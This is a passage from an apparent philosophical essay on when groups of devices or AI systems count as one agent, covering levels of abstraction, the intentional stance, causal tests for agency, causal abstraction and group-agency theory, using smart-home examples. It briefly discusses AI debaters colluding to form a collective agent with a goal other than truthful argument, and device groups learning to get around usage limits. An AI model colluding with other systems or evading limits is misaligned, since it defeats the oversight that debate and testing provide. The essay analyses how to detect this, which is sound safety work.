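| True value of the action | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| Controller's prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Is the prediction exactly right? | No | Yes |
| Average reward that a standard analysis guarantees | At least −0.5 | At least 0.5 |

The controller earns 0.5 on average in both columns, because it has only one action and the equipment is the same. But in the first column, the standard analysis counts the gap between prediction and true value as an error and subtracts a penalty for it. The resulting guarantee is useless because the reward can never be below 0 anyway.

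The optimal value function and the optimal policy (the best way of choosing actions) therefore both change with the boundary. With several actions available, an agent that could distinguish 18.6 from 19.4 might do better than one that only received 19. Moving the boundary does not change the average reward that a given policy earns from the same range of starting conditions.

Many learning algorithms also behave the same wherever the analyst draws the boundary. They use recorded data and a function's predictions from that data, and relabeling the rounding step changes neither.

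Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries many possible futures from the current state, is an exception. It has to return to the same state repeatedly. One way is to copy the computer's entire memory, including its random number generator, so that the same action always has the same result. Another is to replay the earlier observations and actions, in which case random events can turn out differently. Jiang shows that this difference can matter a great deal. If an optimal agent can see more than a learner can, its example may be completely useless to the learner.

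For connected devices, these results suggest that two analysts who draw the boundary of house A's controller in different places should still agree on how much the house spends on heating. If one says that the controller is close to optimal and the other says it is not, they may both be right. But Jiang's results concern a single learner and the processing steps around it, so they do not show what happens when an analyst treats two separate learners, such as the controllers of houses A and B, as one.

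### Agents by redescription

One objection is that the method of abstraction makes agency too easy to gain and lose. Floridi's own example of a pendulum seems to support this. If the observer ignores gravity and air resistance, the pendulum is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. If the observer takes air resistance into account, it becomes adaptable, and if the observer also includes its whistling sound, it becomes interactive. The pendulum then meets all three criteria, but few people would call it an agent.

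Part of the reply is that once analysts have chosen a level, they can't also choose the answer. Either house A's morning heating starts earlier after cold days or it doesn't, and another analyst with the same observables can check. House A can also be an agent at the first level and not at the second without contradiction, much as a street can look straight on a city map and crooked on a surveyor's plan. Floridi thinks the real mistake is to ask for an answer without specifying a level. He compares this with Kant's discussion of whether the world has a beginning in time, a question Kant thought people ask without taking account of how they observe the world.

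This reply works against the charge that anything goes, but it doesn't make the pendulum a convincing agent. The problem may be the criteria, since it is doubtful that slowing down in air changes the rules by which a pendulum moves.

If following a visible rule means that a system is not adaptable, the adaptability criterion also implies that any program that learns by a fixed procedure stops being an agent once someone reads and understands its code. This is the wrong result for a safety tester. If a group of devices learns to get around a limit on its electricity use, understanding its code may help the tester stop it, but doesn't make the group less of a problem.

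### The designer's view

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf object that Floridi and Sanders cannot set aside the designer's level. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, they distinguish the user's view of an artificial agent from the designer's. They imagine an agent controlled by a table. If the agent can't modify the table, they argue, the designer's view shows that it is not a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

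Suppose hub A uses such a table to look up how hard to run the heat pump at each hour and temperature. A resident who has never seen the table might say that the house "decided" to let the bedroom get cold, but the designer could point to the entry that caused it. A description without the table lacks the most important fact for working out who is responsible for the cold bedroom.

Floridi and Sanders could accept much of this, because they separate being a moral agent from being responsible. They could also say that judging the designer's responsibility requires a level of abstraction that includes the designer's choices, while a resident who only wants to predict the morning temperature can use a level without them. The objection then shows that a level suited to one purpose may not suit another, as the wine example did.

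But this reply requires analysts to state their purpose as well as their observables. Otherwise, a manufacturer could describe a device at a level that hides its code and then blame the device for what the code does. The formal definition of a level does not include a purpose. Jan van Leeuwen's *On Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2014) examines how analysts should specify levels, and suggests that a level may need annotations outside its formal definition to explain the perspective behind it.

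### Comparable claims without a rule for choosing

Declaring a level is useful mainly because it makes claims about agents comparable. Suppose one engineer says the two houses are a single agent and another denies it. If the first recorded only the houses' combined demand and the second read both hubs' code, they should compare their observables before arguing about agency. If they used the same observables, boundary and criteria, at least one of them has made a mistake, and they can look for it.

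The method has no rule for choosing the level, and any finite set of observables qualifies. Floridi gives an example of a bad choice in his discussion of artificial life. An observer in space who recorded only population sizes might conclude that cars are the dominant form of life in parts of the world. At a level that included only where things are each day, people would look no different from ants, bicycles or books.

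Floridi suggests that a level of abstraction for studying life should give the same results whichever living species the analyst starts from. An analyst could check a proposed level for collective agents in a similar way, by testing whether it treats several clear examples alike. Clear examples of life are plentiful, but people would first have to agree on some for collective agents made of devices.

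## Treating a group as one agent when that predicts its behaviour

Every group that contains battery A can count as an agent under Floridi and Sanders's criteria, because the criteria do not require a group's members to act together. Another approach is to predict what a group would do if it were one agent with a goal, and compare this with what the devices do. If the predictions are correct, especially after someone changes the group's circumstances, we have a reason to call the group a collective agent.

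### The intentional stance

The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as its designer intended. Anyone who can see how an alarm clock is set can predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. To take the intentional stance, the observer does the following:

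1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes.

Dennett's strategy of predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs works on people nearly all the time, and to a small extent on thermostats. For example, we can predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. Dennett also holds that having beliefs consists only in being reliably predictable in this way, though he admits that he has persuaded few people. An analyst of connected devices can use the strategy without accepting that claim.

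Dennett uses the lectern in his lecture room to answer the objection that the strategy works on everything. We could predict that the lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But we already knew it would stay put and chose those beliefs and desires to fit, so the stance gives us no predictive power we lacked. The same answer applies to any joint goal that an analyst invents for battery A and thermostat B after the event, because it doesn't help predict what they will do next.

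An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. Dennett imagines Martian physicists who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares. They would still miss that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Similarly, an engineer might predict every current in house A without noticing that several other schedules would have warmed the room by evening.

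### A causal test for agents

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn part of this idea into an experiment. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

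The smallest example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start choosing left.

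The experiment involves two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion, such as where the mouse goes. Mechanism variables describe the rules behind these events, such as how slippery the ice is and how the mouse decides. The experimenter changes one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and records whether the remaining one responds. Two further checks separate decisions from goals:

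- A variable is a decision if its rule responds to another mechanism, but stops responding once the variable no longer affects anything. A mouse whose choices did not move it would have no reason to adapt.
- A variable is part of a goal if a decision rule still responds to it after the experimenter has removed its own effects. The mouse's position fails this check, because it matters only as a way to the cheese.

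The algorithm then assigns decisions and goals that are connected in this way to the same agent.

A thermostat fails the test. If someone rewired the heat pump so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process of a program that learns from rewards as an agent, but generally not the finished program, because its policy no longer changes.

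If the devices in house A follow fixed rules and the manufacturer updates those rules when conditions change, the house may pass the test only if we include the manufacturer within the agent's boundary. Whether it passes then also depends on how long the experimenter waits for an update.

It also depends on which variables the model includes, an example of the frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues describe. If the model leaves out a real decision, the algorithm labels the variables that the decision directly affects as decisions instead.

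### From a causal game to a collective agent

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds agents among the variables an analyst supplies, but it does not determine when several agents amount to one agent in a less detailed model. Jørgensen and colleagues address this with causal abstraction, the relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one that predicts the same effects of interventions. Their theory covers only behaviour. In house A, the procedure would go as follows.

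1. **Write the detailed model.** The analyst describes the devices as a causal game, a causal model of decision-makers who affect one another. Its object-level variables might be the battery's charging times, the heat pump's running times and the electricity bill. Each has a mechanism, such as the battery's policy or the supplier's tariff. The policies can depend on each other, so the analyst looks for solutions, which are sets of mechanisms that fit together. There may be more than one.
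2. **Propose a simpler model and match the variables.** Each high-level variable corresponds to one or more low-level ones. "The house's schedule" could correspond to the schedules of the battery and the heat pump. No low-level variable can belong to two high-level ones, but some can drop out altogether.
3. **Translate the values.** If the battery and the heat pump each draw 2 kilowatts, the house draws 4.
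4. **Translate the interventions.** For each change to the low-level mechanisms that the analyst wants to cover, there must be a corresponding change in the high-level model.
5. **Check that the models agree.** Changing the detailed model and then simplifying the result must give the same probabilities as making the translated change in the simple model.
6. **Test for rationality.** The high-level decision rule must be a rational response to every setting of the other high-level mechanisms, given some goal. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use best response, which means choosing a policy with the highest expected utility while treating the other mechanisms as fixed.

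We can write the fifth step as

*P*(τ(*V*) | do(*y*)) = *P*(*V*\* | do(ω(*y*)))

Here *V* stands for the low-level variables and *V*\* for the high-level ones. The function τ translates values, ω translates interventions, and do(*y*) means making the change *y*. If there are several solutions, the whole set of possible probability distributions has to match.

The equation must hold when nobody intervenes and under every intervention the analyst has translated. A model that fits a year of ordinary readings can therefore fail when the tariff changes. A *strong* abstraction also requires every possible change to the high-level mechanisms to have at least one low-level counterpart.

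### The actor and the critic

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a familiar two-part system, the actor-critic program, passes the test. The critic predicts the reward that each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims for accuracy, because its penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and actual reward, while the actor aims for a high prediction. Neither part aims for the reward itself. The critic would do equally well if it correctly predicted low rewards, and the actor would do equally well if the high prediction it followed was wrong.

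Suppose hub A runs such a program to choose between two heating modes, steady and fast. The program gets a reward with probability 0.8 if the room is warm by 7:00 and with probability 0.2 if it isn't. An engineer then replaces the radiators, and the fast mode begins to work better.

| | Old radiators | New radiators |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warm room with steady mode | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a warm room with fast mode | 0.6 | 0.9 |
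| Critic's prediction for steady mode | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Critic's prediction for fast mode | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Actor's choice | Steady | Fast |
| Choice of a single agent that maximises reward | Steady | Fast |

The last two rows match, and the proof shows they match for every combination of probabilities. The simpler model contains the action, the state of the room and the reward, but no critic, and one agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

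At the more detailed level, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds two agents. If an experimenter froze the critic's predictions before the engineer changed the radiators, the actor would keep choosing the steady mode, because it responds to the new radiators only through the critic.

The choice of model matters for safety. Kenton and colleagues discuss a plausible but mistaken diagram in which only the critic is an agent. A standard analysis of that diagram suggests that the program is not trying to influence the room or the reward, although in practice it is. They suggest the single-agent model as a less detailed but accurate alternative, and Jørgensen and colleagues give the argument that it is valid.

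The proof covers one decision and a critic that predicts expected rewards perfectly. A real critic has to learn, and while its predictions are wrong, the actor may choose an action that a reward-maximiser would avoid. The match would then be approximate at best. The simpler model also cannot predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic, because it has no variable for the critic.

### Trivial agents

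The goal that values every outcome equally is a problem here too, because whatever a system does is a best response to it. Any group of devices therefore passes the rationality test. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that describing a group as pursuing this goal avoids false predictions only by making no informative ones.

They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose decision rule differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Thermostat A is at most a trivial agent, because its rule never changes.

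This condition excludes things that never adapt, but it still allows empty goals. Suppose heat pump A switches to a different timetable whenever someone updates the software in hub B, and nobody benefits. The pump meets the condition because its rule changes. If its utility is constant, both timetables are equally good, so it is also rational. It therefore counts as a non-trivial agent, even though its goal explains nothing. An analyst should also require that the goal rule out some of what the group could have done, a requirement that the lectern's supposed desires did not meet.

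Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, their Proposition 16, that can rule out a non-trivial agent at the higher level. It has three assumptions:

- The high-level model is a strong abstraction of the low-level one.
- The low-level components that make up the high-level decision all follow fixed rules, which do not respond to changes in any other mechanism.
- The high-level description of the decision's direct causes keeps all the low-level detail, so that different low-level values never become the same high-level value.

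Under these assumptions, simply grouping devices with fixed rules cannot produce a non-trivial agent. The last assumption is necessary because a loss of detail can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose house A always heats at full power when it is 5 °C outside and at half power when it is 10 °C, and the high-level model records both temperatures as "cold". The house then mostly responds to "cold" with half power in a mild winter and full power in a harsh one. Its rule seems to change only because the model doesn't distinguish the two temperatures.

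The proposition is less reassuring to a safety tester when the AI systems learn, because their rules respond to changes elsewhere. However, a group of adaptive components is not necessarily a collective agent.

### Agents that share a goal

Components with the same goal do not automatically form a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example, which we can adapt to the two hubs. Each hub chooses a day schedule or a night schedule, and both have the following payoff as their goal.

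| | Hub B: day | Hub B: night |
|---|---|---|
| Hub A: day | 1 | 0 |
| Hub A: night | 0 | 2 |

A single agent controlling both hubs would always put both on the night schedule. But if both hubs are on the day schedule, neither can do better by switching alone, because the payoff would fall from 1 to 0. The detailed model therefore has two solutions and the single-agent model has only one, so the simpler model is not a valid abstraction.

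If each hub instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose night, and the single-agent model becomes valid. Whether two devices form a collective agent can therefore depend on how they reason about each other, even when their goal and options stay the same.

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm makes the opposite error in a similar case. They apply it to a person and a robot that share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The algorithm assigns all the decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake, which they say occurs because the example violates one of their assumptions. A tester who used this algorithm on a street of hubs with identical goals might conclude that the hubs were one agent, even though they were stuck in the worse schedule because nobody coordinated them.

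### Countries as collective agents

Most real groups will fit a single-agent model only approximately. Jørgensen and colleagues explore this with a simulation of five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and a citizen's utility is

*U* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

Here *q* is the pollution from the citizen's own country and *Q* is the total from all five countries, while *a*, *b* and *d* vary by citizen. The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second is a loss that grows with the country's own pollution, and the third is the harm from the total. The researchers intervene by lowering *a* for citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

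In the high-level model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. They then tested its predictions on 500 new interventions, under three voting rules:

- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG).** Citizens report their preferences, and payments between them make honesty the best policy. The country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens.
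- **Median.** Each citizen votes for a level and the country adopts the middle vote.
- **Random dictator.** The country draws one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences.

The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the intervention, or their average under the random dictator. The table shows the mean absolute error, added up over the five countries. For scale, average preferences give a total pollution of about 8.

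| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

Jørgensen and colleagues take the low errors as a sign that the collective-agent model captures how the first two voting rules work, and they present such figures as assessments of the *degree* of collective agency. The VCG result is a useful check because the single-agent model is known to be exact in that case. The citizens' utilities add up to a function of the same form as the country's, so the remaining error of 0.062 must come from estimation and training.

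The median result is harder to interpret, because the translation is very flexible. When every country plays its best response, its pollution is

*q* = α/2 − δ*Q*

where α and δ describe the country's preferences. The researchers hold δ fixed and let the network choose α for each country after each intervention. But we can rearrange the equation as α = 2(*q* + δ*Q*), which gives a suitable α for *any* pollution levels. Some translation therefore makes the five countries look perfectly rational under any voting rule that always gives the same result for the same preferences. This includes a rule that picks the level citizens like least.

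The low error under median voting shows that a network could learn the translation from 1,000 examples, but it is weak evidence that the countries are agents. A stricter test would let a country's α change only when its own citizens' preferences change. VCG would pass, because each country's preferences are built from those of its own citizens. The stricter test would also make the simulation more informative about boundaries, by testing whether a country's goal depends only on what is inside the country.

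The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that the interventions have no effect. To show that treating the countries as agents helps, the researchers would need to compare their model with one that predicts pollution from citizens' preferences without using countries' goals.

After each random draw of a dictator, a country acts exactly like an agent with that dictator's preferences. But the next draw may produce a different dictator, so the same intervention can have different results, and no fixed translation predicts them all. The poor result for the random dictator therefore doesn't show that these countries lack goals. A group without a goal and a group whose goal keeps changing can both score badly, and a safety tester would want to know which kind they were testing.

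### An illustration: changing the tariff in house A

In a hypothetical test, battery A needs two hours to charge each night and heat pump A needs two hours to warm the house. Each draws 2 kilowatts and runs only at full power. Electricity costs 10 pence per kilowatt-hour from 1:00 to 5:00 and 30 pence at other times. At first, both devices start at 1:00.

The supplier then adds a daily charge of 50 pence for every kilowatt of the house's highest demand. The two descriptions of the house now give different predictions.

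| Description of house A | Predicted schedule | Highest demand | Cost of the night's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate devices that start when the price falls | Both run from 1:00 to 3:00 | 4 kW | £2.80 |
| One agent that minimises the house's bill | One runs from 1:00 to 3:00 and the other from 3:00 to 5:00 | 2 kW | £1.80 |

The new charge depends on what the two devices do together. A change in the price per kilowatt-hour would be a worse test, because each device could respond to it separately.

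The new tariff has to last long enough for the devices to change their policies, which a surprise charge on a single night would not allow. The tester also has to know how the devices came to follow the cheaper schedule. If an engineer had already programmed them never to run together, they would produce that schedule without adapting to anything. If the manufacturer sent that program after learning about the tariff, the system that adapted would include both the house and the manufacturer. If the two devices found the schedule by separate trial and error, they would still pass the test, because the theory concerns only their behaviour.

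One successful prediction is limited evidence, since the models have to agree under every intervention they cover. The tester could also change when electricity is cheap or how long the heat pump needs to run. Each time, the tester should make the prediction before seeing the result and assume the same goal, so that nobody can adjust the goal to fit the result.

The tester needs a different change to test both houses as one agent. Suppose the cheap period lasts eight hours and the supplier charges for the two houses' *combined* highest demand. If each house staggers its own devices but both start at the same time, the combined demand is 4 kilowatts. One agent controlling both houses would run the four jobs one after another, keeping the combined demand at 2 kilowatts.

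### Testing a grouping and finding one

In each of these cases, someone proposed the group before testing it. Jørgensen and colleagues started with the five countries rather than searching for them among possible groups of citizens. A tester with no candidate in mind has many possible groups to consider.

The eight devices have 4,140 partitions. To count them, we can start with battery A and ask which of the other seven devices are outside its group. If *k* devices are outside, there are as many ways to finish the partition as there are partitions of *k* devices. Adding up the results for every possible choice of outside devices gives

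*B*(8) = Σ C(7, *k*) × *B*(*k*), for *k* from 0 to 7

Here *B*(*k*) is the number of partitions of *k* devices, with *B*(0) = 1, and C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* devices from seven. A third house with four devices would raise the total to 4,213,597.

One experiment can provide evidence about many partitions, so the tester doesn't need 4,140 tariffs. But each partition needs its own high-level model, with a goal for each supposed agent and a way to translate values and interventions. A grouping may fail because the tester chose the wrong goal or translation, or pass because the translation was too flexible, as in the simulation.

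In practice, a tester could use another method to propose candidates and then test those. In the two-house example, modularity gives house A and house B as candidates, and the engineers' membership rules may add others. This saves a lot of work but can miss groups that coordinate without exchanging messages.

The test can reject many groupings and still leave more than one. House A might respond to its own tariff as one agent would, and the two houses together might also respond to their combined charge as one agent would. The actor-critic program likewise has two valid descriptions, one with two agents and one with a single agent. Dennett makes a similar point about rival interpretations of a person's beliefs, where one pattern can be objectively present without excluding another.

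Even a valid model may not determine which components are inside the agent. In the actor-critic proof, the high-level action corresponds to the actor's action alone, and the critic is left out of the matching. The matching therefore doesn't place the critic inside the agent, even though it is natural to describe the result as "the actor and the critic together maximise reward". Freezing the critic would show that the behaviour depends on it, but the behaviour also depends on the electricity supply, so this test meets the same difficulty analysts had in telling components from background conditions.

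### Groups of language-model agents

Jørgensen and colleagues propose using the theory to determine when language-model agents with separate prompts and objectives act as a single agent, but they do not test this. One application they suggest is debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge see which is right. The method relies on the debaters being opponents. If they colluded, they might form a collective agent with a goal other than giving truthful arguments.

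A tester could change the reward for winning and see whether the debaters' joint behaviour still looked like that of two opponents, or like that of one agent with some other goal. Jørgensen and colleagues also suggest that results like Proposition 16 could help rule out collusion. For that, each debater's rules would have to stay fixed when the other's strategy changes, which is hard to achieve in systems built to respond to arguments.

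The closest experimental work is the guessing game that Riedl used to measure synergy. The results suggest that prompting agents to think about one another moves a group from disordered behaviour to a more stable pattern, but Riedl says more work is needed to establish when synergy emerges across tasks and measures. Even when a group has synergy, an analyst applying the causal theory still has to find a goal that predicts how the group responds to a change.

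A similar game could provide such a test. Suppose ten agents each choose a number and learn only whether their total is above or below a target. The experimenter then changes the target without telling them. If all ten lower their numbers by 1 whenever the total is too high, the total falls by 10 and may jump back and forth across the target. One agent controlling all ten numbers could make smaller changes and close in on it. The experimenter could easily repeat the game with many targets, while it is much harder to keep changing the tariff of an occupied house.

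Groups that are still learning pose a further problem, because the causal models describe solutions, in which every agent's policy already fits the others'. Jørgensen and colleagues note that agents that learn at the same time can instead cycle, each changing its strategy in response to the others without ever settling. They suggest treating each complete policy as a single move in a larger game, which would make complicated groups easier to analyse, but the models in their paper do not describe the learning itself.

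## Requiring a group to have its own organisation

Battery A and heat pump A can pass the predictive test even if nothing in the house keeps track of their combined demand. Many philosophers would require more than this before calling the pair an agent. Some say a group must form its own beliefs and goals through a procedure. Others say it must produce and maintain itself, as a living cell does.

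### Companies and crowds

In a 1984 book on collective responsibility, the philosopher Peter French contrasted crowds with corporations, which he said have an internal decision structure. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, explains that this structure consists of an organisational flow chart and rules for making decisions, which together turn the intentions and acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation. For example, when five directors raise their hands at a board meeting, the rules let us describe this as the company deciding to close a factory, which we couldn't do if the same five people raised their hands in a restaurant.

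In house A, the software serves the same function as a company's chart and rules. But a company's chart can be misleading about who decides, and so can an engineer's design document. If the manual says the hub schedules the heating, but the heat pump's controller overrides the hub on cold nights, an analyst should go by what the controller does.

### Beliefs, goals and actions

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a more general account in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. As List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets it out, an agent has at least:

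1. states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs
2. states that motivate it, which serve as its desires or goals
3. a capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

House A might meet these conditions if it records that the living room is at 17 °C, has a target of 20 °C, and runs the heat pump in response. A thermostat arguably meets them too. But to count as a collective agent, the house needs beliefs and goals that belong to the group as a whole.

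For List, being an agent means meeting the three conditions. Unlike Dennett, he treats successful prediction only as good evidence that something is an agent.

List draws on the social sciences to argue that some groups are agents. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that maximise profit, and political scientists have modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. If we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, List says, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. We gain nothing by treating the pedestrians in a street as an agent. Workers on strike coordinate and may share intentions, but List still regards the individual workers as the agents.

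This argument relies on explanatory success, so in practice List's view is closer to Dennett's than it first appears. The difference between them matters most when an analyst can examine the group's internal workings for beliefs and goals, which is often easier with machines than with governments.

### Three devices and a fire

A group that forms its beliefs by majority vote can end up with contradictory ones. Suppose the thermostat, heat pump and battery in house A each have a smoke sensor and a motion sensor. The house must call for help if and only if there is smoke and someone is home. Each device "judges" a question when its program outputs yes or no.

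| | Is there smoke? | Is someone home? | Should the house call for help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heat pump | Yes | No | No |
| Battery | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each device applies the rule correctly to its own judgements. But most devices judge that there is smoke, most judge that someone is home, and most judge that the house should not call, so the majority judgements together break the rule. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

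The group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on whether there is smoke and whether someone is home, then applying the rule. It then calls for help. If it instead votes only on whether to call, it does not call and reaches no conclusion about the smoke. Following one device on every question would also be consistent, but the other two would have no influence. Whether the fire brigade comes therefore depends on the procedure, even when the sensor readings are the same.

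If the group votes on the two conditions, its decision about whether to call does not depend only on the devices' own answers to that question. Suppose the heat pump and the battery both judge that there is no smoke and that nobody is home, while the thermostat judges as before. The devices' answers about calling are still yes, no and no, but the majority now finds no smoke, so the house does not call.

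The group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose we add a third condition, that nobody has cancelled the alarm.

| | Smoke? | Someone home? | Alarm not cancelled? | Call for help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Heat pump | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Battery | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group, voting on the conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The members' judgements and the procedure still fully determine the group's judgement. List accepts this, but denies that a group's view on each question is generally determined by its members' views on that question alone.

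Changing the size of the majority doesn't solve the problem in general. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet all of these demands for connected questions like the ones above:

- It works for every consistent combination of members' judgements.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles each question using only the votes on that question, and in the same way for each.
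- It always gives a complete and consistent set of answers.

A group that needs consistent beliefs therefore has to give up at least one of the other demands. If it votes only on the conditions, it gives up the third demand on the list. Requiring unanimity on each question keeps the group consistent, but it then has to give up the demand to answer every question. In the first fire example, the devices are not unanimous on any of the three questions, so the group would have no view on them.

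### Members of the procedure

The analyst can also use the procedure to identify members. The thermostat, heat pump and battery are members because each has a vote, and a change in any one device's vote can change the result when the other two disagree. A doorbell camera that sends all three the same picture influences their votes, but it is not a member because it has no vote. Hub B could likewise send smoke warnings to house A without becoming a member.

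This is a principled reply to the stopping argument, because a link to a member does not give a component a vote. It also helps distinguish being connected to something from being part of it, a difference Adams and Aizawa accused their opponents of ignoring. List similarly distinguishes people who constitute a group agent from people who merely cause an AI system to exist by designing it. An engineer who wrote house A's voting program and then left is one of the group's causes, while a manufacturer's server that votes every time is a member, however far away it is.

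A component can have a role in the group without having a vote. If the hub counts the votes and places the call, it has no say in the judgement, but the group can't act without it. French's flow chart would presumably include it. A fair rule is therefore that a component belongs to the group if the procedure gives it a part in forming the group's judgements or carrying them out.

The rule is harder to apply when something outside the group determines a member's vote. Suppose the heat pump always copies hub B's reports about smoke. The written procedure places hub B outside the group, but hub B in effect has the heat pump's vote. An analyst who traces the vote back to hub B may also have to trace it to whatever hub B relies on, so the stopping problem returns on a smaller scale.

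### Groups as a kind of AI

List suggests that we can see group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. He borrows the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for voting systems and other procedures that work like computations carried out by people. Many philosophers of mind hold that different materials can support the same mental functions. List likewise thinks agency can have biological, electronic or social hardware, and he expects new technologies to blur the boundaries between them. *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a workshop announcement from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, mentions a similar idea, that corporations are artificial agents because people create and shape them.

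House A could run the smoke procedure entirely on electronic hardware. If a resident were added as a fourth voter, the hardware would be partly biological, but the same conditions for agency would apply. List adds that research on multi-agent systems typically focuses more on how the agents interact than on whether the whole system becomes an agent.

### The objection that only individuals act

Shortly after the Second World War, the philosopher H. D. Lewis argued that only individuals act and answer for their actions. According to Fourie, Lewis thought talk of collective agency was at most shorthand for many individual acts.

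In the fire example, "The house judged that it should call for help" can't simply be shorthand for "most of the devices judged that it should", because in the second table none of them did. But Lewis could offer a longer translation, in which each device made certain judgements and a program combined them by a certain rule. List would presumably accept this translation as accurate but ask whether we can explain the group's behaviour without the shorter description.

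We can explain what a group of three devices does by describing each device, because the whole explanation fits in a table. Nobody could do the same for a firm with 100,000 employees. List's argument is therefore weakest for small groups of machines whose programs we can read. Dennett would reply that the device-by-device explanation still misses a pattern, as his imagined Martian physicists do when they predict a stockbroker's actions from physics alone.

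Velasquez objected on different grounds, arguing that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, although the corporation shapes their intentions. He later distinguished the intrinsic intentions of a conscious mind from "as-if" intentions, which we ascribe to a group either by analogy with people or because someone, such as a court, has declared that we should treat the group as if it had intentions.

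This objection may be right about corporations, but it doesn't help draw the boundary between devices. If real intentions require a conscious mind, the battery presumably has only as-if intentions too, so the objection gives no reason to treat the battery, rather than the house, as the agent. The objection matters more if the proposed agent includes the residents, since they do have conscious minds.

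The dispute continues. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how individuals synchronise their intentions.

### One agent outside, many components inside

*Anchoring Distributed Agency* (Boer and Sileno, 2018) distinguishes an external view of a system from an internal one. The same organisation can accurately be described from outside as a single actor that uses resources to achieve its goals, and from inside as an arrangement of employees in different roles, business units and partners.

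One of their examples is IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Viewers saw one contestant, but Watson contained many question-answering components that produced competing answers, and the system learned to select the best. Watson could give one answer without its components agreeing, and List similarly says that disagreement among members does not prevent a group from being an agent.

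But a system can also look unified from outside without having consistent beliefs. Suppose a phone app presents house A as a single assistant, while the devices settle every question by majority vote. In the original fire example, the assistant would tell the resident that there is smoke, that someone is home and that it does not need to call for help.

The opposite mistake is to count several components as independent when they are not. In the current version of their chapter, Boer and Sileno argue that a program checking another program's answer will tend to defend that answer if both use the same language model and see the same information. If all three devices in house A sent identical readings to the same model, the vote could amount to one judgement counted three times. The procedure would still list three members, so an analyst has to find out where each judgement comes from.

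### Agents that produce their own boundary

Supporters of the enactive approach to the mind, which starts from biology, think that a group needs more than a decision procedure to be an agent. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, object that when engineers call a robot or program an agent, an outside observer has decided where it begins and ends and what counts as success.

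They contrast this with a bacterium. Its chemical processes produce the membrane that surrounds it, and the membrane keeps those processes going. A biologist can study one part of the bacterium or the whole dish, but only the bacterium makes itself a separate individual. This would solve the stopping problem, because the biologist would discover the boundary.

The theory has three conditions, which Stapleton and Froese take from Barandiaran and his co-authors:

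- **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system actively changes its relationship with its surroundings, and these changes come more from within than from outside.
- **Normativity.** The system's goals arise from what it needs in order to continue existing. A bacterium swims towards sugar because it would die without food.

Abel and colleagues drew on the same account for their conditions, but they let the analyst choose the boundary, whereas Stapleton and Froese require the system to produce its own individuality.

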